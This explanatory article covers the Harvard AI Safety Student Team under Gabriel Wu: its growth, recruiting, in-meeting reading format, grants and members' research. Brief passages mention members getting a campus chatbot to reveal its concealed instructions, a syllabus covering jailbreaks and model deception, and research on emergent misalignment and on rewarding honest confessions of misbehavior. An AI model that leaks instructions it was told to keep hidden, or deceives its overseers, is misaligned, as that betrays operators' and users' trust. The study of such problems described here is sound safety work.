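# Gabriel Wu and the Harvard AI Safety Student Team: how a university AI safety group is run

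## Gabriel Wu, the Harvard group and the written record

A university AI safety group is a student organization that teaches its members about the risks of advanced AI and tries to get some of them to work on those risks in research or policy. Harvard's group, the AI Safety Student Team, lists the dangers in *Our Mission*. Somebody could use AI to design a deadlier chemical or biological weapon. People could hand over so many decisions to machines that they lose the ability to steer events. An AI could develop its own goals during training and work against humans to achieve them. The group adds that commercial incentives and rivalry between countries make careful development harder to coordinate.

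Gabriel Wu led the Harvard group while he was a student there. He is now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, where he works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. His biography at MATS, a training program for researchers in the field, lists his directorship of the group and two Harvard degrees, a bachelor's in mathematics and a master's in computer science.

### From fifteen students to about sixty

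Alexander (Xander) Davies founded the group in spring 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team, or HAIST. He told Makanaka Nyandoro of The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that he had the idea after he started machine-learning research and came across arguments that powerful AI systems might be seriously dangerous. He wanted to build the intellectual community "that I wish I'd had" when he first became interested.

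The group began with about 15 Harvard and MIT students who met once a week to read papers on alignment, as the organizers recalled in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a post from late 2022. That autumn it expanded into two sister organizations, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). When Nyandoro wrote about HAIST in March 2023, it had 35 Harvard and MIT students, plus roughly 50 others in its introductory fellowship, a reading group for newcomers. By early 2024, about 60 undergraduates and graduate students were taking part, according to *Strategic Planning*, Nina Pasquini's profile of a member in Harvard Magazine.

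These figures count different things. The March 2023 figure of 35 included MIT students and left out the fellowship. Pasquini's figure of 60 covers everyone who did research or joined reading groups, which may well include some of the newcomers. By that looser count, the group already had about 85 people a year earlier. The group clearly grew in its first year, but it is hard to tell whether it grew much between Davies's last months in charge and Wu's time.

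By autumn 2023 the students were calling themselves the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). *AI Model Based on Harvard President Gay Allegedly Included Instructions Invoking Racist Stereotypes* (Kim and Martinez, 2023), a Crimson article, uses the new name in its account of a minor campus dispute. Another student group had released a chatbot imitating Claudine Gay, then Harvard's president, for the day of her inauguration. AISST members got the bot to print its hidden instructions, which repeatedly included the line that "Claudine is always extremely angry and sassy". Chinmay Deshpande, AISST's communications director, asked the makers to take the bot down because the description played on stereotypes of Black women. The makers answered that it was satire. They took it down that night, as they had already planned to do. The harm was far less serious than the catastrophes in the group's mission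 statement, but getting a model to reveal what its makers told it to conceal is a familiar method in safety research.

The newspaper got the group's name wrong in its first version. Its correction of October 16, 2023 gave the right name and added that Harvard did not at that point recognize AISST as a student group, but did not explain the change of name. The old name remained in use. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023), a grant notice from the following month, refers to the Harvard AI Safety Team, and the AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, its application page for spring 2026, uses both AISST and HAIST.

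Pasquini found the group still unrecognized in early 2024, though its leaders hoped to change that soon. By the 2025–26 academic year, *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025), a handout from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, listed AISST alongside the center's labs and the law school's technology clinic. It describes AISST as a community of technical, law and policy students.

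### Wu as director

Wu became director between March 2023 and early 2024. In March 2023 Davies was still director and Max Nadeau was his deputy, and both were in the class of 2023. In October 2023 Kim and Martinez quoted a new deputy director, Nikola Jurković, but didn't name the director. Pasquini names Wu as director in early 2024. The AI Safety Student Team's blog post *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) names him as director again that autumn, with Jurković as his deputy. Since the two served together later, they may well have started together in 2023, but that is a guess. Wu's undergraduate thesis dates from 2025, so he probably handed over the role by about then.

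Wu's remarks to Pasquini are the best evidence of how he thought about the group. Pasquini was profiling Naomi Bashkansky, a fellow member of the class of 2025 and a competitive chess player who ran AISST's technical programs. Wu described a conversation he and Bashkansky had had the year before about their careers. He had admitted that he could not see himself leaving his path, which led toward academia and away from hands-on safety work. Bashkansky replied that academia might be more comfortable, but that it was "your duty as one of the few people in the world" able to make a difference to do so. She argued that they had an unusual chance to influence how machine learning developed, because they were good at computer science, attended one of the world's best-known universities, and were starting their careers just as the field took off. "That was just such a Naomi thing to say," Wu said.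 By the time of the interview he was planning a career in AI safety.

Harvard Magazine does not claim that this conversation changed his mind, and an anecdote in a friend's profile is weak evidence about what works on students in general. Bashkansky also took for granted that the field is short of people with the right skills, which could be disputed. If plenty of equally able graduates want the same few safety jobs, one more applicant changes little, and the duty is much weaker.

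Wu's memory of being moved by a moral argument doesn't quite fit the group's own advice. In the late-2022 *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organizers reported that they had done well by presenting alignment as a set of interesting technical problems and putting less weight on its moral importance. The two can be reconciled if the technical problems attract people and the talk about duty comes later, among friends. The organizers had roughly the same idea. They wanted members to think about what advanced AI could mean for humanity, and left much of that to the programs themselves and to social occasions.

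### The missing class

Wu also told Pasquini that no class at Harvard dealt with the issue "in the way that we think of it". Bashkansky said safety research had changed so much in five years that courses struggled to keep up, which partly explains the gap. Harvard did teach the ethics of AI, notably through its Embedded EthiCS program, but some students complained that the teaching did not always cover the latest research or policy proposals. On this view, a student group is partly a stopgap, doing work that a department would do if it moved faster.

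A few months later, Wu had data relevant to the complaint. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), which he and Jurković wrote with Hirabayashi and Jain, drew 326 responses. Over half of the students wished that Harvard had more classes on the future impacts of AI. Almost 90% used generative AI, and half worried about its effect on their job prospects. According to the group's blog, 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. As the director and deputy director of an AI safety group, Wu and Jurković had an obvious interest in these answers, and students who care about AI may have been more likely to respond. But the wish for more classes is easy to believe, given how many respondents already used the technology. It is also broader than Wu's, since a student worried about the job market could want a class on AI's future and have no interest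 in alignment.

Harvard has since offered something close to what Wu said was missing. In fall 2025 Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, taught a graduate course on AI safety and alignment. His syllabus, *CS 2881R* (2025), covers jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards), deception by models, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), the possibility of AI systems that improve themselves, economic effects and military uses. Guest lecturers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and groups of students presented experiments in class. Barak disclosed his OpenAI job on the syllabus as a potential conflict of interest and invited students to raise concerns about it.

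Students rated the course 4.43 out of 5 overall, against a department average of 3.99, according to the official evaluation by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (Harvard FAS, 2025). The course enrolled 65 students, 35 of whom responded. Many praised the guest speakers. Most complaints were about late instructions and too little feedback, as one might expect of a course in its first year, and several students wanted more technical depth. One student objected more seriously that the class took the industry's current safety work "as gospel" and left too little room to argue with it.

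Wu's remark was fair in early 2024 but is now out of date, at least for students with the background for Barak's course. Barak asked students to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory, and to know machine learning at the level of an undergraduate course. AISST's introductory fellowship requires only familiarity with basic machine learning concepts, and it runs every semester and every summer. The group was taking applications for spring 2026 within weeks of the course's end. If the one critical student was right, a seminar that starts from current industry research might even make an independent discussion group more useful.

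### What Wu has published

Anyone who wants Wu's own advice on organizing will be disappointed by his posts on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. There are three, and none of them concerns student groups:

- *A Butterfly's View of Probability*, which he wrote as an undergraduate, while the 2024 US presidential election still lay ahead
- *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from October 18, 2024
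- *Why we are excited about confession!*, which he wrote with three co-authors for OpenAI's alignment blog

The first, *A Butterfly's View of Probability*, is a philosophical piece that asks what it could mean to give a candidate a 25% chance of winning an election if the laws of physics are deterministic and the result is already settled. Wu imagines all the universes that differ from ours by some amount, E, and asks in what fraction of them the candidate wins. If E is small enough, the result is the same in all of them and the fraction is 0 or 1. If E is very large, most of them do not contain the candidate. Wu conjectures that in between, where chaos magnifies small differences into large ones, the fraction levels off at a steady value, which he calls the event's "butterfly probability". He concedes that he cannot define this plateau precisely. A commenter added that picking a nearby universe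 "uniformly at random" has no clear meaning until someone specifies a distribution, and that the choice of distribution could determine the answer.

The other two posts are about AI. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) introduces a paper by Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The paper compares methods for estimating how likely a language model is to produce a very rare output. The third post, *Why we are excited about confession!*, by Barak, who taught the safety course, Wu and colleagues, discusses training a model to give a second answer after its first. The second answer earns reward only for being honest about whether the model misbehaved.

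Wu's replies to readers on the forum are about probability too. On his personal website, he listed AI safety first among his academic interests, ahead of theoretical computer science, competitive programming and "amateur philosophy", but did not elaborate. The only sources for his views on running a group are therefore the magazine interview and what AISST did while he was in charge.

### Who wrote the group's lessons

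The group published its detailed advice before Wu became director. Davies announced HAIST online in 2022, a few months after starting it, and encouraged students elsewhere to copy the format. The *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published at the end of that year's autumn semester, lists what had worked and what had gone wrong.

According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, seven other people co-wrote the post, and their names were lost when it moved over from LessWrong. The post credits Sam Marks with organizing the introductory fellowship, Oam Patel with the research program, Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan with the retreats, Bashkansky with the weekly socials, and Davies with much of the outreach. It does not mention Wu. He could conceivably be one of the seven, but nothing in the post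 connects him with the work it describes, and its lessons come from the 2022 organizers.

We can only infer how far those lessons apply to Wu's years. There was some continuity of people, since Bashkansky ran the socials in 2022 and later ran the technical programs under Wu. The group also seems to have acted on its own criticism. In 2022 the organizers regretted putting so much into introductory teaching that practical training in machine learning suffered. By early 2024, with Wu as director, Bashkansky was leading a weekend program to teach machine-learning skills to members with less technical background.

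## Recruiting students and running an introductory reading group

In 2022 the organizers looked for recruits mainly where Harvard's and MIT's strongest technical students talked to one another. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, they posted on the course sites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced math and computer science classes, and wrote to particular majors, graduate programs and student clubs. Davies worked hard on the wording and changed it for each audience. The organizers also asked well-connected members, who often knew people through problem-set groups, to message their friends directly and recommend the program.

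MIT's participants dropped out at a much higher rate than Harvard's, and the organizers suspected this was partly because fewer of them had joined with friends. But when recruiting relies on friends, a student who knows nobody in advanced math may never hear about the program. Policy students now have other ways to find it, such as the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy*, a guide for law students that lists the group's fellowships among the places to start.

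### The pitch

Davies had another reason for leading with the technical problems: he wanted room for people with different motives, including those who would never warm to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The organizers told other groups to copy the approach.

They may be right that the technical pitch works, but they didn't test it against a message about human extinction. Davies also credited much of the original group's success to an earlier semester of outreach about existential risk, when organizers gave away copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. So at least some of the first members had heard the moral case before the technical one. That matters less for the fall 2022 intake, which was much larger and reached well beyond the original circle.

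A technical pitch also attracts people who like AI but have little interest in making it safe. One organizer told a student who had helped start a group at the University of Southern California that many applicants to the research program were like this. Some might still become interested in safety, but the organizer did not want to use the group's resources to teach machine learning to people who would "just go off and work in capabilities", meaning work on making AI more powerful.

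### What Harvard undergraduates believed in 2024

The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* gives some idea of how students might respond to a blunter pitch. Wu says on his website that he led the survey, and describes it as the first Harvard survey of student perspectives on AI. The Harvard Undergraduate Association commissioned it.

The authors collected anonymous responses from April 18 to April 24, 2024, through an email from the association and the mailing lists of the undergraduate houses. One hundred randomly chosen respondents got $10 gift cards. Of the 326 students who responded, the authors excluded 53 who failed an attention check, which began "While using generative AI, I have been abducted by an alien" and then told students which option to pick. The headline figure of 40% is therefore a share of 273 students, although the AI Safety Student Team's blog reported it as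 the result of a "326-participant study".

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the statement about extinction that these students agreed with. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures had signed it. The survey's abstract slightly overstates the students' view by saying they called for "the same urgency" as for pandemics and nuclear war. The original statement only puts extinction risk "alongside" such dangers.

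With 273 responses, chance alone could move the figure by about six percentage points in either direction. Self-selection is a bigger problem. Computer science students were overrepresented and social science students underrepresented, which the authors attributed to technology enthusiasts being more likely to open a survey about AI. They did not think this affected the results much, but that is doubtful for the extinction question. Ninety-eight respondents had taken a computer science class on AI or machine learning, and they were significantly more likely to agree with the statement (p = 0.005). If such students were also more likely to fill in the survey, as they probably were, 40% is too high for the college as a whole.

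This bias is less of a problem for a recruiter, since students who take AI classes are the ones the group most wants to reach. Many of them would apparently accept the moral argument if somebody made it, but few were preoccupied with it. Of 134 hand-sorted answers to an open question about respondents' biggest concerns, 44 were about job loss and nine were about extinction. Ticking "agree" also takes almost no effort, while the fellowship takes two hours a week for most of a semester. The results are therefore compatible with the organizers' approach, but they don't show which pitch would recruit more students.

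### Who gets in

Davies ran the original group in spring 2022 and roughly limited membership to people "considering career in alignment". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posted as Xander123, he stressed that the team was for people who already planned to go into the field, and was not an introductory program. He thought it was very important that everyone took the subject seriously, and advised other groups to set a similar bar even if that meant starting with about five people. The members' knowledge varied widely as a result, but Davies did not mind, because newcomers could learn from a well-chosen paper and the others could learn from explaining it.

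An introductory course is meant to reach people who have not yet decided, so a filter like that makes no sense for it. In fall 2022, the joint Harvard and MIT fellowship drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, or roughly 57%. The AI Safety Student Team later said that in a typical semester at Harvard, it received over a hundred applications and accepted around half. That would make a class of about fifty, which fits the Crimson's count from March 2023. Participants have ranged from undergraduates to postdocs.

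The career filter moved to a later stage. In its membership application, which probably dates from 2025, AISST tells applicants that they should normally have finished one of the introductory fellowships first, and warns of "a high bar". The group then had around 95 members across the college and Harvard's graduate schools. This order has a clear advantage over Davies's original one, because a facilitator who has spent eight weeks discussing papers with a student has a fair idea of how serious they are. The career plans a student states in the first week are weak evidence.

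Barak's course, the other main way into the subject at Harvard, screened students for skill at the start. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the staff considered students' interest, background and score on a "homework 0". The homework was to recreate a paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in many other ways. Students who could do this would have little need for the introductory fellowship.

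### How a meeting works

The organizers started from AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a public curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. Participants in Ngo's course were supposed to read at home and come ready to talk. The Harvard group followed that format in spring 2022, but in the fall the organizers moved all the required reading into the meeting.

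In *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, Marks and Davies (2023) describe two-hour meetings in which everyone reads a text in silence, discusses it, and then moves on to the next. The group provided food and printed copies of the readings.

Marks and Davies thought that participants understood more when they did the reading during meetings. Nobody had rushed through the texts an hour beforehand, and anyone who got stuck on a basic point could ask the facilitator on the spot. Discussion improved because the reading was fresh. The organizers had worried that longer meetings would tire people out, but this did not seem to happen, perhaps because participants kept switching between reading and talking. These are the organizers' impressions of two semesters with different participants, but it is hard to doubt the main benefit, that everyone in the room has done the reading.

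One problem with this format is that people read at different speeds. Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so someone who finishes a text in 20 minutes has to wait another ten. The Harvard facilitators usually waited for the slowest reader and gave the others optional texts. Marks and Davies advise groups with very slow readers to start talking before everyone has finished, and to suggest that those readers look at the texts ahead of time. Davies also kept spare readings for people who had already read the assigned one.

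A facilitator also has to keep track of time, since a discussion that runs over leaves less time for the next text. Marks wrote a private guide for facilitators with suggested discussion times, points to raise, and readings to drop if the meeting ran late. Even with the guide, a facilitator has to decide whether to let a good discussion continue or move on to the next paper.

In fall 2022, all but one of the reading-group leaders had done research on their group's topic. Most were PhD students, and the organizers had confirmed most of them over the summer. The organizers believed that having leaders who knew the field improved the discussions and gave the program credibility. Few student groups could match this. Over a dozen organizers each spent more than ten hours a week on all the two groups' activities, well over 120 hours a week in total. They acknowledged that smaller groups could not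 do this, and thought it important to make one or two core programs great before expanding.

### Fitting the curriculum to the room

AGISF had seven meetings of an hour and a half, or 10.5 hours in total, and participants did the reading outside the meetings. The fall 2022 version had ten two-hour meetings, or 20 hours in total, including time for the reading. Participants therefore spent almost twice as long in meetings, but their total commitment grew by much less, and may not have grown at all if they had been doing the assigned reading properly for AGISF.

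The organizers shortened the ten-meeting course. In December 2022 they planned to release a version with nine meetings, and the one Marks and Davies published had eight, for a total of 16 hours. They kept most texts under 20 minutes and left out projects, AI governance and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from what they do).

The organizers also tested the readings during the fall program. The 13 cohorts covered the same material each week but met on different days, so the organizers watched how the earlier cohorts responded to a text. If people were not getting much out of it, the organizers looked for a clearer explanation of the same idea, or occasionally switched to a new topic, before the later cohorts met. Sometimes they gave different cohorts different texts. They do not report the results of these comparisons, and with about ten people in a cohort and a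 different facilitator in each, only a large difference would have been visible. But a text that confuses a whole cohort is easy to spot, and replacing it that week is much better than learning about the problem from a survey in December. Any group with at least two cohorts could do the same.

The course was meant only as an introduction. In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Quick takes* (November 2023), Stein-Perlman estimated that a person needs about 20 hours of focused reading to get "basic context" on AI risk, and complained about the lack of good reading lists. Marks replied with the Harvard curriculum, which by then had about an hour of reading a week for seven weeks, or roughly a third of Stein-Perlman's estimate.

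### Why more than half of the participants left

Of the 130 or so people who enrolled at Harvard and MIT in fall 2022, about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote their update at the start of December. That is 46% of those enrolled and about a quarter of those who applied. Retention differed between the two universities. Marks and Davies give an attrition rate of around 40%, apparently for Harvard alone. If so, and if each university had half the participants, only about a third of MIT's participants were still attending.

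The organizers were still working out what had gone wrong at MIT. Besides the shortage of friend groups, they suggested three possible causes: the program had started later in the semester, it had no office and met in scattered classrooms, and MIT students might dislike reading groups. The first two are easy to fix. MIT's group has since gotten an office, where its cohorts meet.

A commenter on the update asked whether ten people per group (130 people in 13 groups) was too many. It may have been, since a quiet person can go unnoticed in a group of ten. But MAIA, the MIT group, still advertises semester cohorts of about ten on its fall 2026 *Get Involved* page, now with two facilitators each. Its online summer cohorts have around six people and one facilitator.

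The organizers also blamed the order of the material. Many participants named recent interpretability work as their favorite part of the course, but the course did not cover it until weeks 7 and 8, after many others had left. Other favorites were specification gaming, in which an AI follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, and goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal in training that proves wrong in new situations. The organizers decided to move the technical material earlier. Only those who stayed saw weeks 7 and 8, so we don't know whether the people who left would have liked them as much.

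The organizer who worried about training capabilities researchers saw a reason to keep AGISF's opening weeks on safety: people with no interest in the subject could drop out before they reached the technical material. On that view, some attrition is useful. The student from Southern California had combined AGISF with a more practical curriculum, ML Safety Scholars, and thought that students preferred the practical material, especially the coding assignments. AGISF seemed better at making the case that advanced AI could threaten humanity this century, which many of the group's members still did not accept. An organizer who wants both high attendance and members who care about the risks may have to mix the two kinds of material from the first week.

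Attrition also makes the participants' own ratings hard to interpret. Those who answered Harvard's final survey gave the program 8.6 out of 10. The average rating for how much they were considering a career in AI safety was 7.4, up from 4.7 at the start. Marks and Davies warn that part of this rise probably came from selection. If, for example, the 40% who left had started with an average of 2, the 60% who stayed would have started at 6.5, and their real increase would be 0.9 points instead of 2.7. Only about 45% of participants answered the first survey and 65% the second, which adds uncertainty.

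The governance reading groups kept 14 of their 15 people that semester. The commenter who had asked about group size guessed that these were mostly people already interested in governance, which is probably right given such small numbers.

### The fellowship under Wu and after

By summer 2024, with Wu as director, policy had become a standard part of the AI Safety Student Team's (AISST) introductory program, which offered a technical track and a policy track, in Boston or online. AISST admitted mainly students at Boston universities, along with recent graduates and working professionals who would be in the city that academic year. It ran nearly the same program in summer 2025, and the spring 2026 version differs little except that it has no online option.

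| | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical track | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Policy track | 8 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| In person | 2 hours, with dinner | 2 hours, with lunch or dinner | 2 hours, with lunch or dinner |
| Online | 1 hour | 1 hour, plus about 1 hour of reading beforehand | Not offered |

Most of the 2022 design has lasted: a small cohort, an experienced facilitator, a meal, and a two-hour meeting with no homework. Online participants in 2025, however, did the reading before meetings, as in the original AGISF. They spent about as much time on the course as everyone else, but they could not be sure that the others had done the reading. In 2023, Marks and Davies said they did not know whether silent reading would work over video.

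In 2022, the group's facilitators were PhD students and professionals. By 2025, the group had lowered the bar, and its facilitators were graduate students and upperclassmen with experience in safety research or policy. The change may have reduced the facilitators' expertise, but in 2022 the group had so many better-qualified people that most ordinary members could not facilitate, and the organizers admitted that they had given those members too little to do. Organizers now also try to put people with similar backgrounds in the same cohort, so that a law student, for example, isn't placed in a discussion pitched at computer scientists.

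AISST has had to update its policy readings to keep up with events. For spring 2025, its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* advertised four questions: how fast AI would progress, what risks it carried, how regulators could audit the most advanced systems, and whether special hardware could stop irresponsible people from building powerful models. A year later it had seven. The organizers kept the first two and replaced the others with questions about legal liability, competition with China, US export controls on chips, early measures such as mandatory disclosures by AI companies, and whether to pause AI development, seek American dominance or cooperate internationally.

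Other groups use much the same format. MIT's fall 2026 fellowship also lasts eight weeks, with dinner and no outside work, but it requires no background in machine learning. CAIAC, a student group at Columbia, offered a *Technical Fellowship* in spring 2025 with weekly small-group meetings, dinner and no homework.

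## Training members for research: skills, mentors, space and money

The introductory fellowship includes about 16 hours of reading and discussion about AI safety, but doesn't require students to train a model or run an experiment. Research takes those skills, and the Harvard and MIT groups did little to teach them in fall 2022. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* lists this among the organizers' important mistakes. The organizers had planned to spend more of the semester on machine-learning skills and research, but the introductory course drew more strong applicants than they expected, and they chose to teach those applicants instead. They worried that they would make the same choice every semester.

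Organizers can easily make the mistake of neglecting existing members, because two hundred applicants need an answer by a certain date, while work with members can be postponed. At MIT, the organizers ran no advanced meetings until late in the term, and they thought this kept members from forming the kind of community that Harvard had.

### What committed members did in 2022

Harvard's members met every week to read a piece of research, usually one that somebody had requested in the group chat, often because it had come out that week. One organizer later admitted that this was not an especially good way to choose readings and that they had been lucky. The organizer thought most of the value came from putting people who already took the risks seriously in a room together, and advised groups without such people to run something more structured.

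At MIT, Eric Michaud led a reading group on the science of deep learning, with about eight active participants. It did little to attract newcomers, which the organizers had hoped it would do, but it kept experienced members interested and gave them research ideas. Members could also question visiting researchers, compete at forecasting, and attend a debate on whether research into reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) reduces or increases risk.

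The most ambitious program paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with mentors in safety or governance research. The organizers didn't plan it until well into the semester, so it began in late October, and most of the students did little research before the term ended. One organizer guessed there were six to ten projects, with one to three students on each, and almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer believed the students were mostly gaining skills, except on a few projects where a mentor had taken on a student to assist with work already under way. When pitching some of the other projects, the organizer told students outright that the results probably wouldn't help with alignment.

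That seems reasonable for a first project, since a beginner can learn to run an experiment whether or not anyone needs the answer. But it takes mentors' time, and the organizers expected to have too few mentors for all the capable students. The program also did little for the committed members the organizers felt they had neglected, most of whom were too busy to join.

### Projects or skills first

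The student who had helped start a group at the University of Southern California asked what a technically able person should do after the introductory course. The student guessed that research came first, then outreach and facilitating, then reading groups, and finally social events. The organizer who replied was probably Marks, since the reply discusses what to change in the next introductory course. The organizer also put research first, followed by more training in machine learning, reading groups and then outreach, and thought social events hardly mattered.

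The main disagreement is about outreach, and Harvard's surplus of qualified facilitators explains much of it. A group without them may have to have its best students facilitate or run no course. The organizer was unsure how the ranking would apply elsewhere.

The student's group also had nobody with the research experience of Harvard's mentors, and was considering letting students lead their own projects. The organizer advised against it for three reasons:

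- Students were unlikely to get much out of projects they had thought up themselves, especially with no mentor to help shape them.
- A badly mentored project is frustrating, and might put a student off the group or the whole subject.
- Teaching machine-learning skills seemed almost as valuable and was much easier to do well.

The first two reasons are convincing, though the organizer was drawing on a program only about six weeks old. The third is more doubtful. Someone who has learned to train models still needs a research problem and a person who can tell good problems from bad ones, so a skills course only postpones the search for a mentor. But the organizer made that search sound less daunting. The student had imagined senior researchers giving an hour a week or less, and the organizer thought an hour a week with a project group was plenty. The two groups were also asking for mentors who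 could work remotely, and a small group far from Boston could do the same.

### Weekends and bootcamps

The 2022 organizers' first remedy was a January 2023 bootcamp for students who were interested in AI safety but had little machine learning experience. They ran it with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a local nonprofit, and modeled it on MLAB, an earlier bootcamp run by the research organization Redwood Research.

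In 2022, a member of the Harvard AI Safety Student Team (AISST) who could not yet code a neural network had mostly reading to do. That changed while Wu was director, when Bashkansky's weekend program for less technical members gave the group its own regular training. AISST was still offering "Saturday technical training" in autumn 2024, presumably the same program.

MAIA, the MIT group, runs a bootcamp with CBAI called CAMBRIA. It takes place outside the semester and requires only Python and introductory linear algebra. Participants follow the curriculum of ARENA, a training program for alignment research engineers. They work through transformers (the design behind today's language models), reinforcement learning and interpretability, aiming to be able to reproduce published machine-learning papers in code. MAIA also offers ARENA to its members, with hired teaching assistants.

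The bootcamp's timing probably matters as much as its curriculum. Members were too busy for research during the fall 2022 semester, and a January bootcamp does not compete with problem sets. Barak's course avoids the same problem by giving credit. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, students in the course learned to replicate important safety papers and then produced new research. For students who meet the prerequisites, the course provides much of what the 2022 organizers wished they had offered.

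### Retreats

The two groups held two retreats in fall 2022, and 85 people attended at least one. Many of the most engaged introductory fellows went, along with facilitators, mentors and guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that provided much of the groups' funding. The organizers thought the retreats were unusually effective. Several participants at each said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field, and many followed up about staying involved.

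People say such things at the end of a good weekend, and the organizers had invited many of the students most likely to say them. The follow-ups are better evidence because they took some effort after the retreat. The commenter who had wondered about the size of the reading groups thought the retreats were more like mini-conferences, and asked whether smaller, more selective ones would have let people get to know each other better. That was a fair question, since the average retreat had more than 40 people. But a large retreat also lets a sophomore meet several working researchers in two days, and the organizers reported that students often cited such conversations as highly important for getting more involved.

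MIT and Harvard now hold a joint retreat every semester. Past retreats have included sessions on building a transformer from scratch and replicating papers, so they also teach some of the same skills as the bootcamps. edwardf8 (2026), who attended one of these workshops, describes them in *Are we cooked?* as a way to focus people who have shown interest in reading groups "by surrounding them with other like-minded people". The writer means this as praise, but it is also a reason for caution, since a student surrounded by people who agree may become more committed without having heard a better argument.

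### The office, the organizers' time and the grants

The 2022 organizers credited much of the Harvard group's success to its office. Members worked there by default, newcomers ran into experienced members, and nearly all meetings took place there. By early 2024, the group's office was a sunny space at the corner of Church and Brattle Streets, with a whiteboard covering one wall from floor to ceiling.

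Students supplied most of the labor. The organizers worked more than 1,500 hours in total over the three months, and several worked on the groups mostly full-time. They described their task management as inadequate. Organizers sometimes did not know who was doing what and duplicated one another's work.

Harvard Magazine reported that a philanthropic donor paid for AISST's office and operations. The donor was almost certainly Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The money went through CBAI. Open Philanthropy recommended one early grant of $151,678 to lease the Harvard office. Other grants covered teaching, bootcamps and running costs.

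| Date | Amount | Purpose | Grant notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, and a student research program at Harvard and MIT | Good Ventures |
| 2023, probably March | $151,678 | Office lease for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office for MAIA | Good Ventures |
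| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of both groups | Good Ventures |
| Undated | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and teaching, including support for both groups | Open Philanthropy |

The four grants solely for the student groups total about $2.5 million. The two from late 2023 total $1.16 million, and the groups together received almost exactly the same amount in October 2024, less than a year later. The two groups therefore probably cost a little under $1.2 million a year to run, with roughly half going to Harvard. If the $550,000 lasted a year, it came to about $9,000 for each of the roughly 60 people then taking part in AISST, though some of it also went on outreach to students who never joined.

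Few student clubs have budgets like this. Other groups can copy the silent reading and the weekly skills session for the price of some printing and pizza, but they can't afford a similar office. Open Philanthropy did spend a smaller sum, $78,000, on a multi-day workshop that CBAI ran for organizers of university groups.

The October 2024 grant seems to be the latest public one for operating costs. The groups evidently still had money in 2026, when MAIA offered members a 24-hour office, computing power and hired teaching assistants. edwardf8 wrote that year that groups like these got most of their funding from effective altruist sources such as Open Philanthropy, which by then had renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Davies had wanted people with no interest in effective altruism to be able to join, and they may well feel free to, but the group depends heavily on a funder from that movement.

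### Twenty-five papers in a summer

The AI Safety Student Team made its strongest public claim about research in autumn 2024, during Wu's time, when it announced in a blog post that its members had released "over 24" technical papers and governance works since June 1. The number is accurate if one includes an article by the evaluation organization METR about tests that Jurković worked on as an intern, which brings the works described in the post to 25.

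Fourteen of the 25 papers had at least one AISST author who was a doctoral student, a postdoc, a recent PhD or a professional researcher. Two people account for nine of those. Claudio Mayrink Verdun, a Harvard postdoc, contributed to five, and Samuel Marks, by then a safety researcher at Anthropic, also contributed to five, including one with Mayrink Verdun. Marks was one of the group's teachers, having run the introductory fellowship in 2022, so it would be odd to count his papers as a product of its teaching.

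Some of the work also has little to do with catastrophic risk. Three of Mayrink Verdun's papers deal with machine learning in MRI scanning, chiefly how to measure uncertainty in a reconstructed image, and would be more useful to a hospital than to an alignment researcher. A fourth proposes a way to make image search results more representative of different groups of people. The papers may still be excellent, and one won a best student paper award at a major signal-processing conference.

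The other 11 came from current undergraduates or students who had graduated that year. Rowan Wang, of the class of 2027, contributed to a paper on "circuit breakers", which detect harmful patterns in a model's internal activity and divert the model before it produces harmful text. Oam Patel, who had organized the 2022 research program, contributed to a study of how chatbots represent their users. The researchers found that a model internally represents a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. When they set the internal marker for status to low, the model was more likely to recommend cheap flights. Carson Ezell was a first author of a paper arguing that auditors cannot properly judge an AI system's safety if they can see only its inputs and outputs. Cole Salvador was the sole author of a report on government licensing of large AI projects.

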